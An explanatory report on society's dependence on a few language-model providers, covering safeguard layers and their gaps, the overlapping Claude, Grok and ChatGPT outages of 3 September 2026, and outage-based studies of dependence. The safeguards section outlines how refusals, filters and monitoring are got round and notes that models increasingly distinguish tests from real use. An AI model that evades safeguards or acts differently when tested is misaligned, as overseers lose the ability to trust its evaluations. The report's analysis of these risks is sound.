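# Societal dependence on language models and the scale of misuse when safeguards are bypassed

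## What dependence and safeguards mean

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers requests in words or code and can operate other software. By the companies' own counts, more than a billion people use one every week, and many firms and governments have built them into their daily work. This creates two problems. The first is dependence. If a popular model goes down, makes the same mistake everywhere or disappears from the market, everyone who relies on it is affected at the same time. The second is misuse. A model that can draft a contract can also help with fraud, so companies build in safeguards, but some people bypass them. Whether the first problem makes the second worse is an open question, and the answer depends on the definitions of several terms that people often use loosely.

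### Models, providers and agents

A provider is a company that runs a language model and sells or gives access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest. To make a model, the company first trains a network on a huge body of text, gradually adjusting the network's numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well what comes next in a text. The company then trains the network further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it tends to follow instructions but decline some of them.

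Most people encounter language models in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Other companies' software also sends requests to these models through a programming interface (an API), so a hospital clerk may be using a language model without knowing which company made it, or even that it is there.

The parameters of most leading models stay on machines that the provider controls, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. The provider can therefore change the model, restrict it or switch it off for everybody at once, and a fault can reach everybody just as quickly. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them and alter them. Nobody can switch off a copy on a customer's own computer, so an open-weight model is good protection against a provider withdrawing its model, but nobody can supervise what the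 copy's owner does with it.

An agent is a language model set up to carry out many steps on its own with software tools. One consumer example is OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes each dot as running all the time, flagging changes in the user's email and calendar without being prompted, and browsing websites on its own remote computer. With permission, a dot can sign in to the user's accounts. It can also make payments, but the user must confirm each one.

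### How many users, how few providers

OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, Mediasat reports. The weekly figure had passed 1 billion only in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). That is a monthly count, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025, according to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. TVN24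 warns against comparing weekly counts with monthly ones, since a person who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but few of the weekly ones.

These totals are uncertain in other ways too. OpenAI acknowledges in its own study, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause double counting. The totals for different products can't be added together, because many people use more than one. Use also varies widely between countries, which the global figure doesn't show. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put use above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

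OpenAI's finance chief put the number of businesses using its products at 2.5 million in September 2026 (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, which announced the first million, counted every organisation that actively pays for business use, so a two-person shop counted the same as a bank. Anthropic's disclosures give more detail on customer size. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them brought in $10 million or more. The $100,000 group includes more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

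Few companies develop the models that society depends on, mostly for financial reasons. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the market as highly concentrated. At the time, a leading model could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, mainly for computing power, skilled staff and data. Established companies also had the advantage of training new models on data from users of their old ones. The report found little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure, which are parts whose failure brings down the whole system. It warned that a problem with one widely used model could harm finance, healthcare and other critical sectors together.

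This is a worry about systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through a large part of a system, such as finance, or hits that part all at once. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four levels at which this risk can arise. A single model may serve so many applications that its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Several models may fail together because their makers trained them on similar data. A model may be part of a large online platform that spreads its output. A model may also be used within an institution, such as a court, a bank or a police force, whose decisions then reflect the model's faults.

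A second provider offers less protection if models' failures are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. As an invented example, if two services are each down for 1% of the hours in a year and fail independently, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime coincides with the other's, both are down together for almost 44 hours. Overlapping outages do occur, as on 3 September 2026.

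### From use to dependence

Dependence, which none of the user counts measures, is how much a person or institution loses when a model becomes unavailable or gives wrong answers. The loss is smaller if another tool can do the job, if switching is quick, and if the people involved can still do the work themselves.

Two hypothetical insurance offices each send the same model 400 requests a day and get back 400 draft letters to claimants. The first has a contract with a second provider, which it tests every month, and its staff still write one letter in ten themselves. The second has built its software around a single model, and the clerks who used to write the letters have left. If the model becomes unavailable for five working days, the first office needs half a day to switch providers and sends 200 letters late. The second office's remaining staff can write only 40 letters a day, so 1,800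 of the week's 2,000 are late. A usage log from before the outage would show no difference between the offices, even though the second had nine times as many late letters.

The two offices also differ if the model stays available but makes an error, such as misreading an exclusion clause. Staff who still write letters by hand have a fair chance of noticing within days. In the other office, the error may continue until a claimant complains. This kind of dependence is harder to see from outside than the kind an outage exposes, and a backup contract does little about it because the office won't switch to the backup until someone notices the error.

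Growing use of models therefore doesn't by itself show that people depend on them. Friar reports from OpenAI's own study that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. Some of that probably led to dependence, but someone may ask a model for fifty things a day and barely miss any of them if it became unavailable. Large contracts are similarly ambiguous. The big companies that pay Anthropic may well pay OpenAI too, and whether that protects them depends on whether anyone has tested switching between the two.

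### Four layers of safeguard

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use of a model. A bypass occurs when someone gets the model to give help that its safeguards should have prevented. Providers of the leading models generally combine four kinds of safeguard, each with its own gaps.

Trained refusal comes from the second stage of training, when the provider rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. It works at the moment of answering and often extends to wordings the provider didn't anticipate. But it is a learned tendency that isn't guaranteed to work, and it can fail in contexts far from the training examples. The model also has little information beyond the conversation, so it may be unable to distinguish a locksmith from a burglar who types the same question, or to recognize a harmful project when someone asks for it in pieces that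 each look innocent.

Filters are separate programs, usually smaller models, that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Providers can fix them quickly because adjusting a filter doesn't require retraining the main model. Filters work best when the dangerous content is recognisable from the text. When the harm lies in the purpose, as with a polite email used in a scam, the text contains nothing for a filter to detect. Stricter filters also block more teachers, doctors and security staff who have good reasons to ask.

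Account monitoring covers many conversations over time, so it can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. The provider can then close the account or alert the police. Monitoring also produces much of the public evidence of misuse, such as Anthropic's records of misuse of Claude. But by the time a pattern is visible, the user may already have the help they wanted. Someone who loses one account can also open another or spread the work over several providers, each of which sees only a fragment.

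Access limits restrict who can use a model or some of its abilities. They include identity checks, release to selected customers and caps on use. A person without access cannot misuse a model, so these limits are in one sense the strongest safeguard. They do not stop an approved user who later decides to misuse the model, or someone who has stolen an approved user's password. They also shut out legitimate users, which does more harm the more those users depend on the model.

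An open-weight model loses most of these safeguards. It is still trained to refuse harmful requests when it is released, but whoever downloads it can remove that behavior with further training. Filters run only if that person keeps them running, and the original developer can no longer monitor accounts or limit access.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The same review found that reliable testing before release is getting harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model will behave after release.

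### A simple account of scale

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm or commit a crime. How much harm comes of it depends on more than whether a bypass exists. A rough way to put it is:

harmful outcomes = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of harm from the help

The last term, uplift, is how much more harm an actor can do with a model than with the other means available. If a fraudster would succeed 30% of the time with a search engine and a phone, and 35% of the time with the model, the uplift is five percentage points, or one more success in every 20 attempts. If bypassing a safeguard only produces an answer that was in any library, the uplift is zero.

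In a hypothetical case, 1% of 10,000 attempts get past the safeguards, which leaves 100. If the help is decisive in 1 of 20 of those, there are 5 harmful outcomes. If 10% got past instead, there would be 50. The formula is linear in each term, so a provider can reduce harm as much by halving the number of attempts as by halving the share that get past the safeguards.

These averages can hide large differences between users. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 attempts come from idle users, of whom 0.5% get through and none causes harm. The other 2,000 come from capable criminals, of whom 3% get through, with an uplift of 1 in 12. The totals are the same as before, with 100 getting through (40 idle users and 60 criminals) and 5 harmful outcomes, but the criminals cause all 5 with only a fifth of the attempts. Anyone who instead averages the uplift over all 10,000 attempts gets 1 in 60 and predicts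 fewer than 2 harmful outcomes. The people most able to bypass a safeguard are plausibly also the most able to use what it blocks, so this error would tend to understate misuse.

A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection if people can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If account monitoring cuts them off after ten attempts, the chance is just under 10%. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be independent. Once somebody finds a bypass, it may well work for anyone who learns of it until the provider fixes it, and on a model with a billion users it works everywhere the model is used. The fix also reaches all those users at once, which is an advantage of having few providers.

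The formula leaves out severity altogether. Five stolen deposits and five disabled hospitals both count as five.

### Three ways dependence could enlarge misuse

Each of the following is a hypothesis, and each acts on a different part of the formula.

More users may bring more attempts at misuse and make those attempts harder to spot. The first effect follows almost directly if a constant fraction of people have bad intentions, but the case for it is weaker if serious criminals are few and would have come anyway. The second can be illustrated, again with made-up figures, by a service that handles a billion harmless requests a day and 10,000 harmful ones. If its monitoring flags 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers face 9,000 real cases among a million false alarms, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real. With only 100 million harmless requests and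 the same 10,000 harmful ones, about 1 flag in 12 would be real. But if harmful requests grow in step with harmless ones, that proportion stays the same and only the reviewers' workload grows. This hypothesis concerns use more than dependence, since it would hold even if every user could move to another tool tomorrow.

Models inside institutions may give attackers more to exploit. If an agent can read a company's mail and sign in to its accounts, attackers have more reason to target it, and each successful bypass could do more damage. Something similar has already happened with a model integrated into a platform. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, which is built into the social network X and produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale. X supplied both the model's users and the audience for the images. But an institution can also limit an agent's permissions and use models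 in its own defence. Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence that access tends to grow faster than protection.

Reliance may also add to harm directly, by making a model harder to withdraw when its safeguards fail and so prolonging the failure. Suppose the 10,000 attempts are made each month and a new bypass raises the share that gets past the safeguards from 1% to 10%. Each month that the model stays in service then leads to 50 harmful outcomes instead of 5. A provider whose customers could all switch within a day might withdraw the model. One whose customers include hospitals with no fallback has a strong and legitimate reason to wait. Much depends on whether the provider can fix the fault while the service is running. A new filter is often enough, but the decision is harder when the provider can close the bypass only by removing an ability its customers need.

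## The overlapping AI outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all failed for part of the same morning. A firm that used one of them and kept another as a backup may have lost both. The companies logged the failures almost minute by minute but disclosed much less about the causes, and the value of a backup provider depends largely on whether those causes were connected.

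### The morning by the clock

The first outage affected Claude. Anthropic began investigating errors in several models at 9:26 a.m. US Eastern time and announced fifteen minutes later that it had identified the cause, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (IsDown, 2026), a copy of the company's status updates. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) lists the Claude website, the programming interface, the coding tool Claude Code and the workplace agent Claude Cowork among the affected products. By 11:25 only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had more errors than usual.

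xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and now also goes by the name SpaceXAI, reported problems with Grok at 9:30. The website, the mobile apps and the programming interface all failed, and so apparently did the version of Grok inside the social network X, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI opened its incident, for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, only at 10:43. It applied a mitigation 34 minutes later, as IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records.

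| Service | First notice (Eastern) | End | Length | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | 2 h 50 min | "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | 3 h 37 min | outage at a Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | 2 h 12 min | "routing error" |

Ticong (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services had open incidents for 93 minutes, from 10:43 to 12:16. Few people can have been without all three for that long, since Anthropic called its outage partial and OpenAI said that ChatGPT was unavailable for "some users". The overlap was probably worst in the 34 minutes before OpenAI's mitigation, since most Claude models recovered soon afterwards. Recovery was uneven, and OpenAI's status page still listed degraded performance when a reporter for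 Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* checked it after the mitigation.

Some reports added Google's Gemini and described four simultaneous failures, but the evidence for the fourth is thinner. Tauschek cites reporting by Ars Technica that outside monitors measured a sharp rise in user complaints and failed requests between about 10:45 and 11:15. Google confirmed no outage and listed no incident for that day in its public service history. Ticong left Gemini out of the 93 minutes because consistent start and recovery times were not available for it. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database run by an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts Gemini among the disruptions "confirmed by the companies". The entry is wrong about Gemini, and anyone who counts outages from such databases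 will repeat the mistake.

### What the companies disclosed about causes

The first theories concerned the big cloud companies, which rent computers and network connections to much of the industry. Schoon's *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* suggested that morning that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, might be involved, because complaints about it were rising too. Microsoft did have a fault at about that time, but traced it to an authentication setting in its Exchange Online email service, according to The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, denied any significant disruption, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

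OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had begun at around 10:43, but did not explain the error or its cause. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and told Gizmodo only that there was an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation. It blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users.

SpaceXAI did not name those partners, but Anthropic is one of them. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A second Memphis site serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, a failure that took down Grok more likely involved the second site, where the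 rivals share a building.

The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a common cause. Their first notices came four minutes apart. Claude's users received "overloaded" errors, which are to be expected when a company suddenly loses part of its computing power and sends the same number of requests to the rest. But an internal mistake at Anthropic could also have produced these errors. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, either because Anthropic moved the work to other sites or because the two faults were unrelated. Anthropic has not confirmed a connection with Memphis.

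Nothing comparable links OpenAI to the other two. Its trouble began 77 minutes after Claude's, and it described a different kind of fault.

The companies could have settled much of this by publishing fuller accounts, as OpenAI had done twice that summer. OpenAI (2026) blamed an outage on 23 July on failed network maintenance at an outside supplier. It attributed another outage two days later to its own incompatible configuration update, which disrupted logins (OpenAI, 2026). None of the three companies appears to have published a similar write-up of the 3 September outages. Based on what they have disclosed, the events are still best described as overlapping outages, two of which have a plausible but unconfirmed shared cause.

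Anthropic's business with SpaceXAI has since grown. The May agreements came to $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes. In its own October filing, Anthropic put the figure at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, and at up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If the two services share a weak point in Memphis, more of Claude probably depends on it now than in September.

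### An outage with a known shared cause

The Cloudflare failure of 18 November 2025 is a useful comparison because its cause is known. Tauschek traces it to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated traffic. Cloudflare distributed the oversized file throughout its network, and the software that processes customers' traffic failed. The main disruption lasted just over three hours. Cloudflare runs machines around the world so that a fault in one place doesn't have to affect the others, but this gave little protection because the company had sent the same faulty file to all of them.

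OpenAI (2025) describes how this affected it as a large Cloudflare customer, though it refers to Cloudflare only as an outside networking provider. From about 6:30 to 9:40 a.m. Eastern, some people got errors when they opened ChatGPT, the video site Sora or OpenAI's developer site in a browser. The phone apps for ChatGPT and Sora kept working, as did the programming interface and the systems behind it. People locked out of ChatGPT on a laptop could have switched to their phones, and businesses whose software called the models directly had no outage. Traffic began to recover as soon as Cloudflare reversed the change.

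The failures of 3 September look different. Claude's and Grok's programming interfaces failed along with their websites, so the trouble wasn't confined to the route between browsers and working models. The three outages also started up to 77 minutes apart and ended up to 51 minutes apart. Neither difference rules out a shared supplier, since its customers may fail at different times if some have more spare capacity than others. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open the possibility of a dependency that no public status page covers. But any single-cause explanation for all three outages must account for both differences.

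### How failures can spread between rivals

Outages that spread through shared suppliers are well documented. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat, Slack and many other services. Outages can also spread through a supplier's supplier. In June 2025, as Tauschek recounts, Google distributed a faulty policy update within its cloud. The fault took down third-party storage that several Cloudflare services relied on, and those services failed too. A customer who had bought from both companies as a precaution would have had trouble with both.

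Suppliers' defences can also prolong a failure. In the outage of 23 July 2026, OpenAI's services had begun to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific when its automatic protection against malicious floods of traffic caused a second round of disruption. Full recovery took about three more hours.

Failures might also spread through customers. When a service goes down, people switch to a rival's, and some companies' software switches automatically. Programs also tend to retry failed requests. In a hypothetical case, a service receives 1,000 new requests a second, and customers' software retries each failed request up to three times. The service gets 1,875 attempts a second if half of all attempts fail, and 4,000 if they all do. The extra load can keep a service down after the original fault is gone, and retries can also overload the backup service when customers switch to it.

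Whether one service can absorb another's customers during an outage depends heavily on their relative sizes. If one service has ten times the traffic of another, and each can handle 10% more than its normal load, the large one can just cope when the small one fails and all its customers switch. But if the large one fails and only 2% of its customers switch, the small one's traffic rises 20% above normal and overloads it. Leading providers may have little spare capacity. Anthropic wrote in its October filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

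Tauschek raises the possibility that this happened on 3 September, and ITPro reports speculation on X that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. The order of events doesn't fit that explanation very well. ChatGPT has by far the most users of the three, so it should have been the hardest to overwhelm, and its problems began more than an hour after the others'. The case is better for Codex, since rival coding tools may be closer to it in size. The timing also fits better for a move from ChatGPT to Gemini. The reported spike in Gemini's failures began two minutes after OpenAI opened its incident and ended two minutes before the mitigation, as it might have if people locked out of ChatGPT had tried Gemini. But a brief network fault that affected both would look the same from outside. Only the providers' traffic records could settle the question, and the providers have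 not published them.

One earlier incident hints that when an AI service fails, its users may overload its rivals. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages on the morning of 4 June 2024, as Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported. Perplexity displayed a notice that it was getting a lot of questions and had "reached our capacity", according to a news report copied in Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?*. A rush of ChatGPT users is an obvious explanation, but Perplexity could have reached capacity for other reasons. The spread of load between AI rivals is still a conjecture, with a sound mechanism but very little direct evidence.

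### What a backup provider is worth

If a service is down 1% of the time, a customer without a backup loses about 88 hours of service a year. Adding an equally reliable second provider cuts that to the 53 minutes in the earlier example if the two fail independently, but doesn't reduce it at all if they always fail together.

Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere between. If *p* is the share of time each service is down and *r* is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then

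share of time with both down = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.1, both services are down at once for about nine and a half hours a year. That is roughly eleven times the 53 minutes expected if their outages were independent, but still far less than the 88 hours expected with one service alone. A slightly correlated backup is therefore well worth having, but it doesn't justify a promise of near-perfect service.

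Failures can be correlated even if the providers share no supplier and no customer ever switches between them. Suppose both services go down only during the busiest third of the hours, when demand peaks and engineers are making changes, and each is down for 3% of that time. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, both will be down at once for about 2 hours 38 minutes a year, three times as long as if the same downtime were spread evenly over the year.

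How surprising the outages of 3 September were depends on how often each service is assumed to be down. If three independent services are each down 1% of the time, the same arithmetic gives about 32 seconds a year when all three are down together. The incidents that morning overlapped for 93 minutes, which would seem to rule out coincidence. But if each service has some kind of open incident 5% of the time, which is plausible for partial faults, the expected overlap is about 66 minutes a year, and that morning's overlap is only weak evidence against coincidence.

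How badly the morning's outages affected a customer depended on which pair of services it used. Going by the incident times, a firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve had a working backup for the first 4 of Claude's 170 minutes of disruption. With ChatGPT in reserve, it had a backup for the first 77 minutes, until ChatGPT had an incident too. Perplexity's users had reported no problems when Gizmodo checked.

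All of this assumes that the customer can switch models. Ticong points out that software written for one company's interface needs a switching mechanism set up in advance. She suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the task without it. Tauschek adds that a second model may handle the same prompts differently, and that customers should limit automatic retries to avoid overloading the backup. A backup does little against mistakes that the models share, a separate problem that researchers have studied in simulated markets.

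### Counting disruption days

The most detailed count of AI outages over time comes from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, where people report problems with online services. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.7 million US reports between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Ookla counts a disruption day whenever a service receives more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

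Each service has its own threshold, so the counts don't show that Claude was some twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's monthly median fell from a peak of 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, so a day needed roughly 12,000 to 22,000 reports to count. Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025. If Ookla took Claude's median over the whole period, those months would have lowered it, and by early 2026, when Claude had many more users, a fairly minor fault could have produced enough reports to pass the threshold.

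Growth in users is probably not the whole explanation. ChatGPT's median fell even as its user numbers rose, so more users do not necessarily mean more complaints. Ookla found that Claude's bad days clustered around surges in demand, releases of new models and periods of instability, and Axios reported in May that Anthropic had been struggling to meet developers' needs and had imposed tight limits on use. The increase from 6 to 51 came mostly from Anthropic, which grew faster than its capacity, and the 2026 figure is 12 if Claude is excluded.

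Complaint counts are a rough measure of an outage. They don't show how many people were affected or how long the fault lasted, and people may blame the wrong service, especially when several are in the news. The totals also depend on where people complain. On 3 September, Downdetector received thousands of reports about the various disruptions, while *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), from the smaller monitoring company Pulsetic, shows reports about Claude peaking at 185 an hour.

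### The harm on record

The records for 3 September establish loss of access and some knock-on failures. According to Schoon, Cursor confirmed its own outage and attributed it to those of Grok and Claude. The IT department at Duke University in North Carolina logged an incident covering ChatGPT, Codex and any other service that relied on OpenAI's models. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) records that staff declared it resolved at 2:33 p.m., more than an hour and a half after OpenAI closed its own incident. The university did not estimate how much work people lost.

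There is less evidence for the larger claims. A Forrester analyst told ITPro that downtime "can quickly translate into lost revenue", which is reasonable as a general warning but doesn't estimate that morning's losses. Tauschek warns more specifically that an agent may fail halfway through a long task, with only some of its changes made. This is a real hazard, but he gives no example from 3 September. Press reports about that day contain no total for money lost and no account of physical harm. The record of an earlier Claude outage, on 23 June, is similar. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), another AI-generated entry, classes that outage as an incident because it disrupted users, and notes no reports of direct physical harm.

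Serious losses could still have gone unreported, since firms have little reason to publicise a wasted morning. To find them, researchers need to compare outage dates, such as those in the AIDA outage registry, with records of the work people did at the time.

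## What people stop doing when a model is unavailable

Surveys are a poor guide to dependence. A programmer who says she couldn't work without a language model may be right, or may just dislike the idea. Comparing users with non-users is little better, because early adopters may already be more skilled, more motivated or busier. An outage or a ban avoids most of this problem, since access ends for reasons unrelated to the individual user. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Code* that people take up a tool at different times, which makes its average effect harder to estimate, whereas a ban takes effect for everyone on the same day.

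To measure the effect of losing a model, researchers need to estimate what people would have done if they had kept it. They usually look at a similar group that kept its access, or at the same people on ordinary days. Suppose programmers in one country lose a model and their weekly output falls from 100 changes to 90. In a neighbouring country that kept the model, output falls from 100 to 96 because of a public holiday that both countries observe. The loss of the model then accounts for a fall of 6, and the holiday for the other 4. This calculation is valid only if output in both countries would have fallen by the same amount had neither lost the model.

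Outage studies measure the loss that remains after people have switched to another model or done the work by hand, so they come close to measuring dependence. But an outage of a few hours shows little about what a month without models would do. Heavy use also causes some outages, so these fall on busy days, which can hide part of the drop in work.

### A registry of outages and a public record of trading

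The most detailed study of this kind concerns people who run automated trading programs on public blockchains. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) first assembled a registry of AI outages, the AI Incident and Disruption Archive. It draws on 8,189 reports from status pages, engineering write-ups, archived web pages, news and developer forums. Many were duplicates (the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets for one outage), and merging them left 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026.

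That total overstates the number of AI failures. Only 3,085 of the incidents belong to companies that make models. Most of the rest are faults in cloud services, coding platforms and blockchain infrastructure, which Wu used as a check. Of the model makers' incidents, 709 affected developers' tools and lasted between an hour and a day. The companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports, so it was not unusual that they disclosed little about the outages of 3 September.

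A blockchain is a shared public ledger. On some blockchains, such as Ethereum, anyone can publish programs that hold and move money. Wu followed operators who profit from the order and timing of transactions on these blockchains. Some use arbitrage, buying a token in one market and selling it for more in another within a single transaction. Some use sandwich attacks, trading just before and just after a stranger's order to profit from the price movement it causes. Others use liquidations, repaying part of a risky loan and taking the borrower's collateral at a discount. The ledger records when an operator publishes a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could measure building programs and running them separately. The data cover about 5 million trades by 8,516 addresses. An address is a cryptographic key, and one firm may have several.

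The daily model relates the number of operators who release a new trading program to the hours of Anthropic or OpenAI outage on that day and the three days before:

expected number on day *t* = exp(*a* + *b*₀*H*ₜ + *b*₁*H*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*H*ₜ₋₂ + *b*₃*H*ₜ₋₃ + weekday effect + month effect)

Here *H*ₜ is the number of outage hours on day *t*, and each *b* measures how strongly an hour of outage affects releases on the same day or one, two or three days later. The weekday and month effects stop the model from mistaking a quiet Sunday or a slow August for the effect of an outage. An eight-hour outage multiplies the expected number by exp(8*b*). Wu's estimates are:

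| Day | Ratio to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

A ratio of 0.67 means that 67 operators release a new program for every 100 expected to do so without an outage. In the statistical model, each hour of outage cuts the number by the same proportion, about 5%, so a four-hour outage would give a ratio of about 0.82. The operators published 2,709 of these programs on Ethereum in 650 days, or only about four a day, so an eight-hour outage probably holds back one or two that day.

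The ratio also averages over all operators, including those who don't use the affected services. If only half of all operators use them, and the rest release at their normal rate, the users' releases must have fallen to about a third of normal.

By the third day, releases were back to normal or above. Wu suggests that an outage delays both programs awaiting final tests that day and programs at an earlier stage that would have been ready two days later. That is plausible, but the intervals are too wide to show that the second day after an outage is worse than the first. Even with the rebound, releases over the four days together were about 15% below normal, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

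Several checks support the result. The same operators also publish many contracts unrelated to trading, and the number who do so barely changes on outage days (a ratio of 0.94, with an interval that includes 1). Faults at cloud companies don't explain the drop, and four other ways of identifying the operators give ratios between 0.62 and 0.73.

Other results are weaker. In an hour-by-hour analysis, the number of new programs falls to 68% of normal during OpenAI outages, but only to 96% when outages at all the model makers are included, and the second figure is compatible with anything from a large fall to a large rise. On Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, the number of operators releasing programs hardly changes during OpenAI outages and falls to 88% of normal two days after a long outage at Anthropic or OpenAI. Wu tested many outcomes, so a few would look like effects by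 chance. The slowdown on Ethereum is probably real, but it could be anywhere from a tenth to a half.

### Dependence in building and in running

Programs that were already running kept trading. Across all outage hours, arbitrage on Ethereum ran at 0.99 of its usual rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02), and sandwich attacks also stayed close to normal. Liquidations were an exception, falling to between a quarter and a half of the comparison level in most of Wu's estimates. Wu doesn't explain this drop, but liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and the drop didn't reliably begin and end with the outages.

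Arbitrage unsurprisingly continued. A winning program has to decide within milliseconds, and a request to a model over the internet takes seconds, so such a model can't be choosing the trades. The operators depend on models almost entirely for writing the programs.

The effect of an outage depends on whether a company used a model to build its systems or needs one to run them. A company that used a model to write its payroll software can still pay its staff during an outage, but if its customer service sends every question to a model, those questions go unanswered as soon as the outage starts. When a company depends on a model only for building, an outage delays repairs and improvements, so a short one may do almost no harm. After a month, the payroll software could be out of step with a new tax rule, and the difference between the two kinds of dependence would be smaller.

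Many investors read the news and trade on it within minutes. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that the volume of share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies whose shares were held by institutions that trade often. It was also larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to digest it. Prices also moved less, which suggests that some of the missing trades would have come from people with information to act on.

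Trading volume fell by about 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Eight outages is a small sample, and many other things affect trading volume. But *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, reports a similar fall of 5.6% among small investors, from a comparison of five-minute periods inside and outside outages. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a test using false outage dates found no similar fall.

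A 6% fall in trading doesn't measure investors' losses, and some investors may have been better off not trading. Cheng told Lee that fears of one outage shutting down the market are unwarranted, because large institutions usually have several competing tools. That is more reassuring about an outage at one provider than about a morning like 3 September. Cheng is more concerned that everyone might come to trade on the same model's advice, which would be a problem even if the model never went down.

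### Italy's month without ChatGPT

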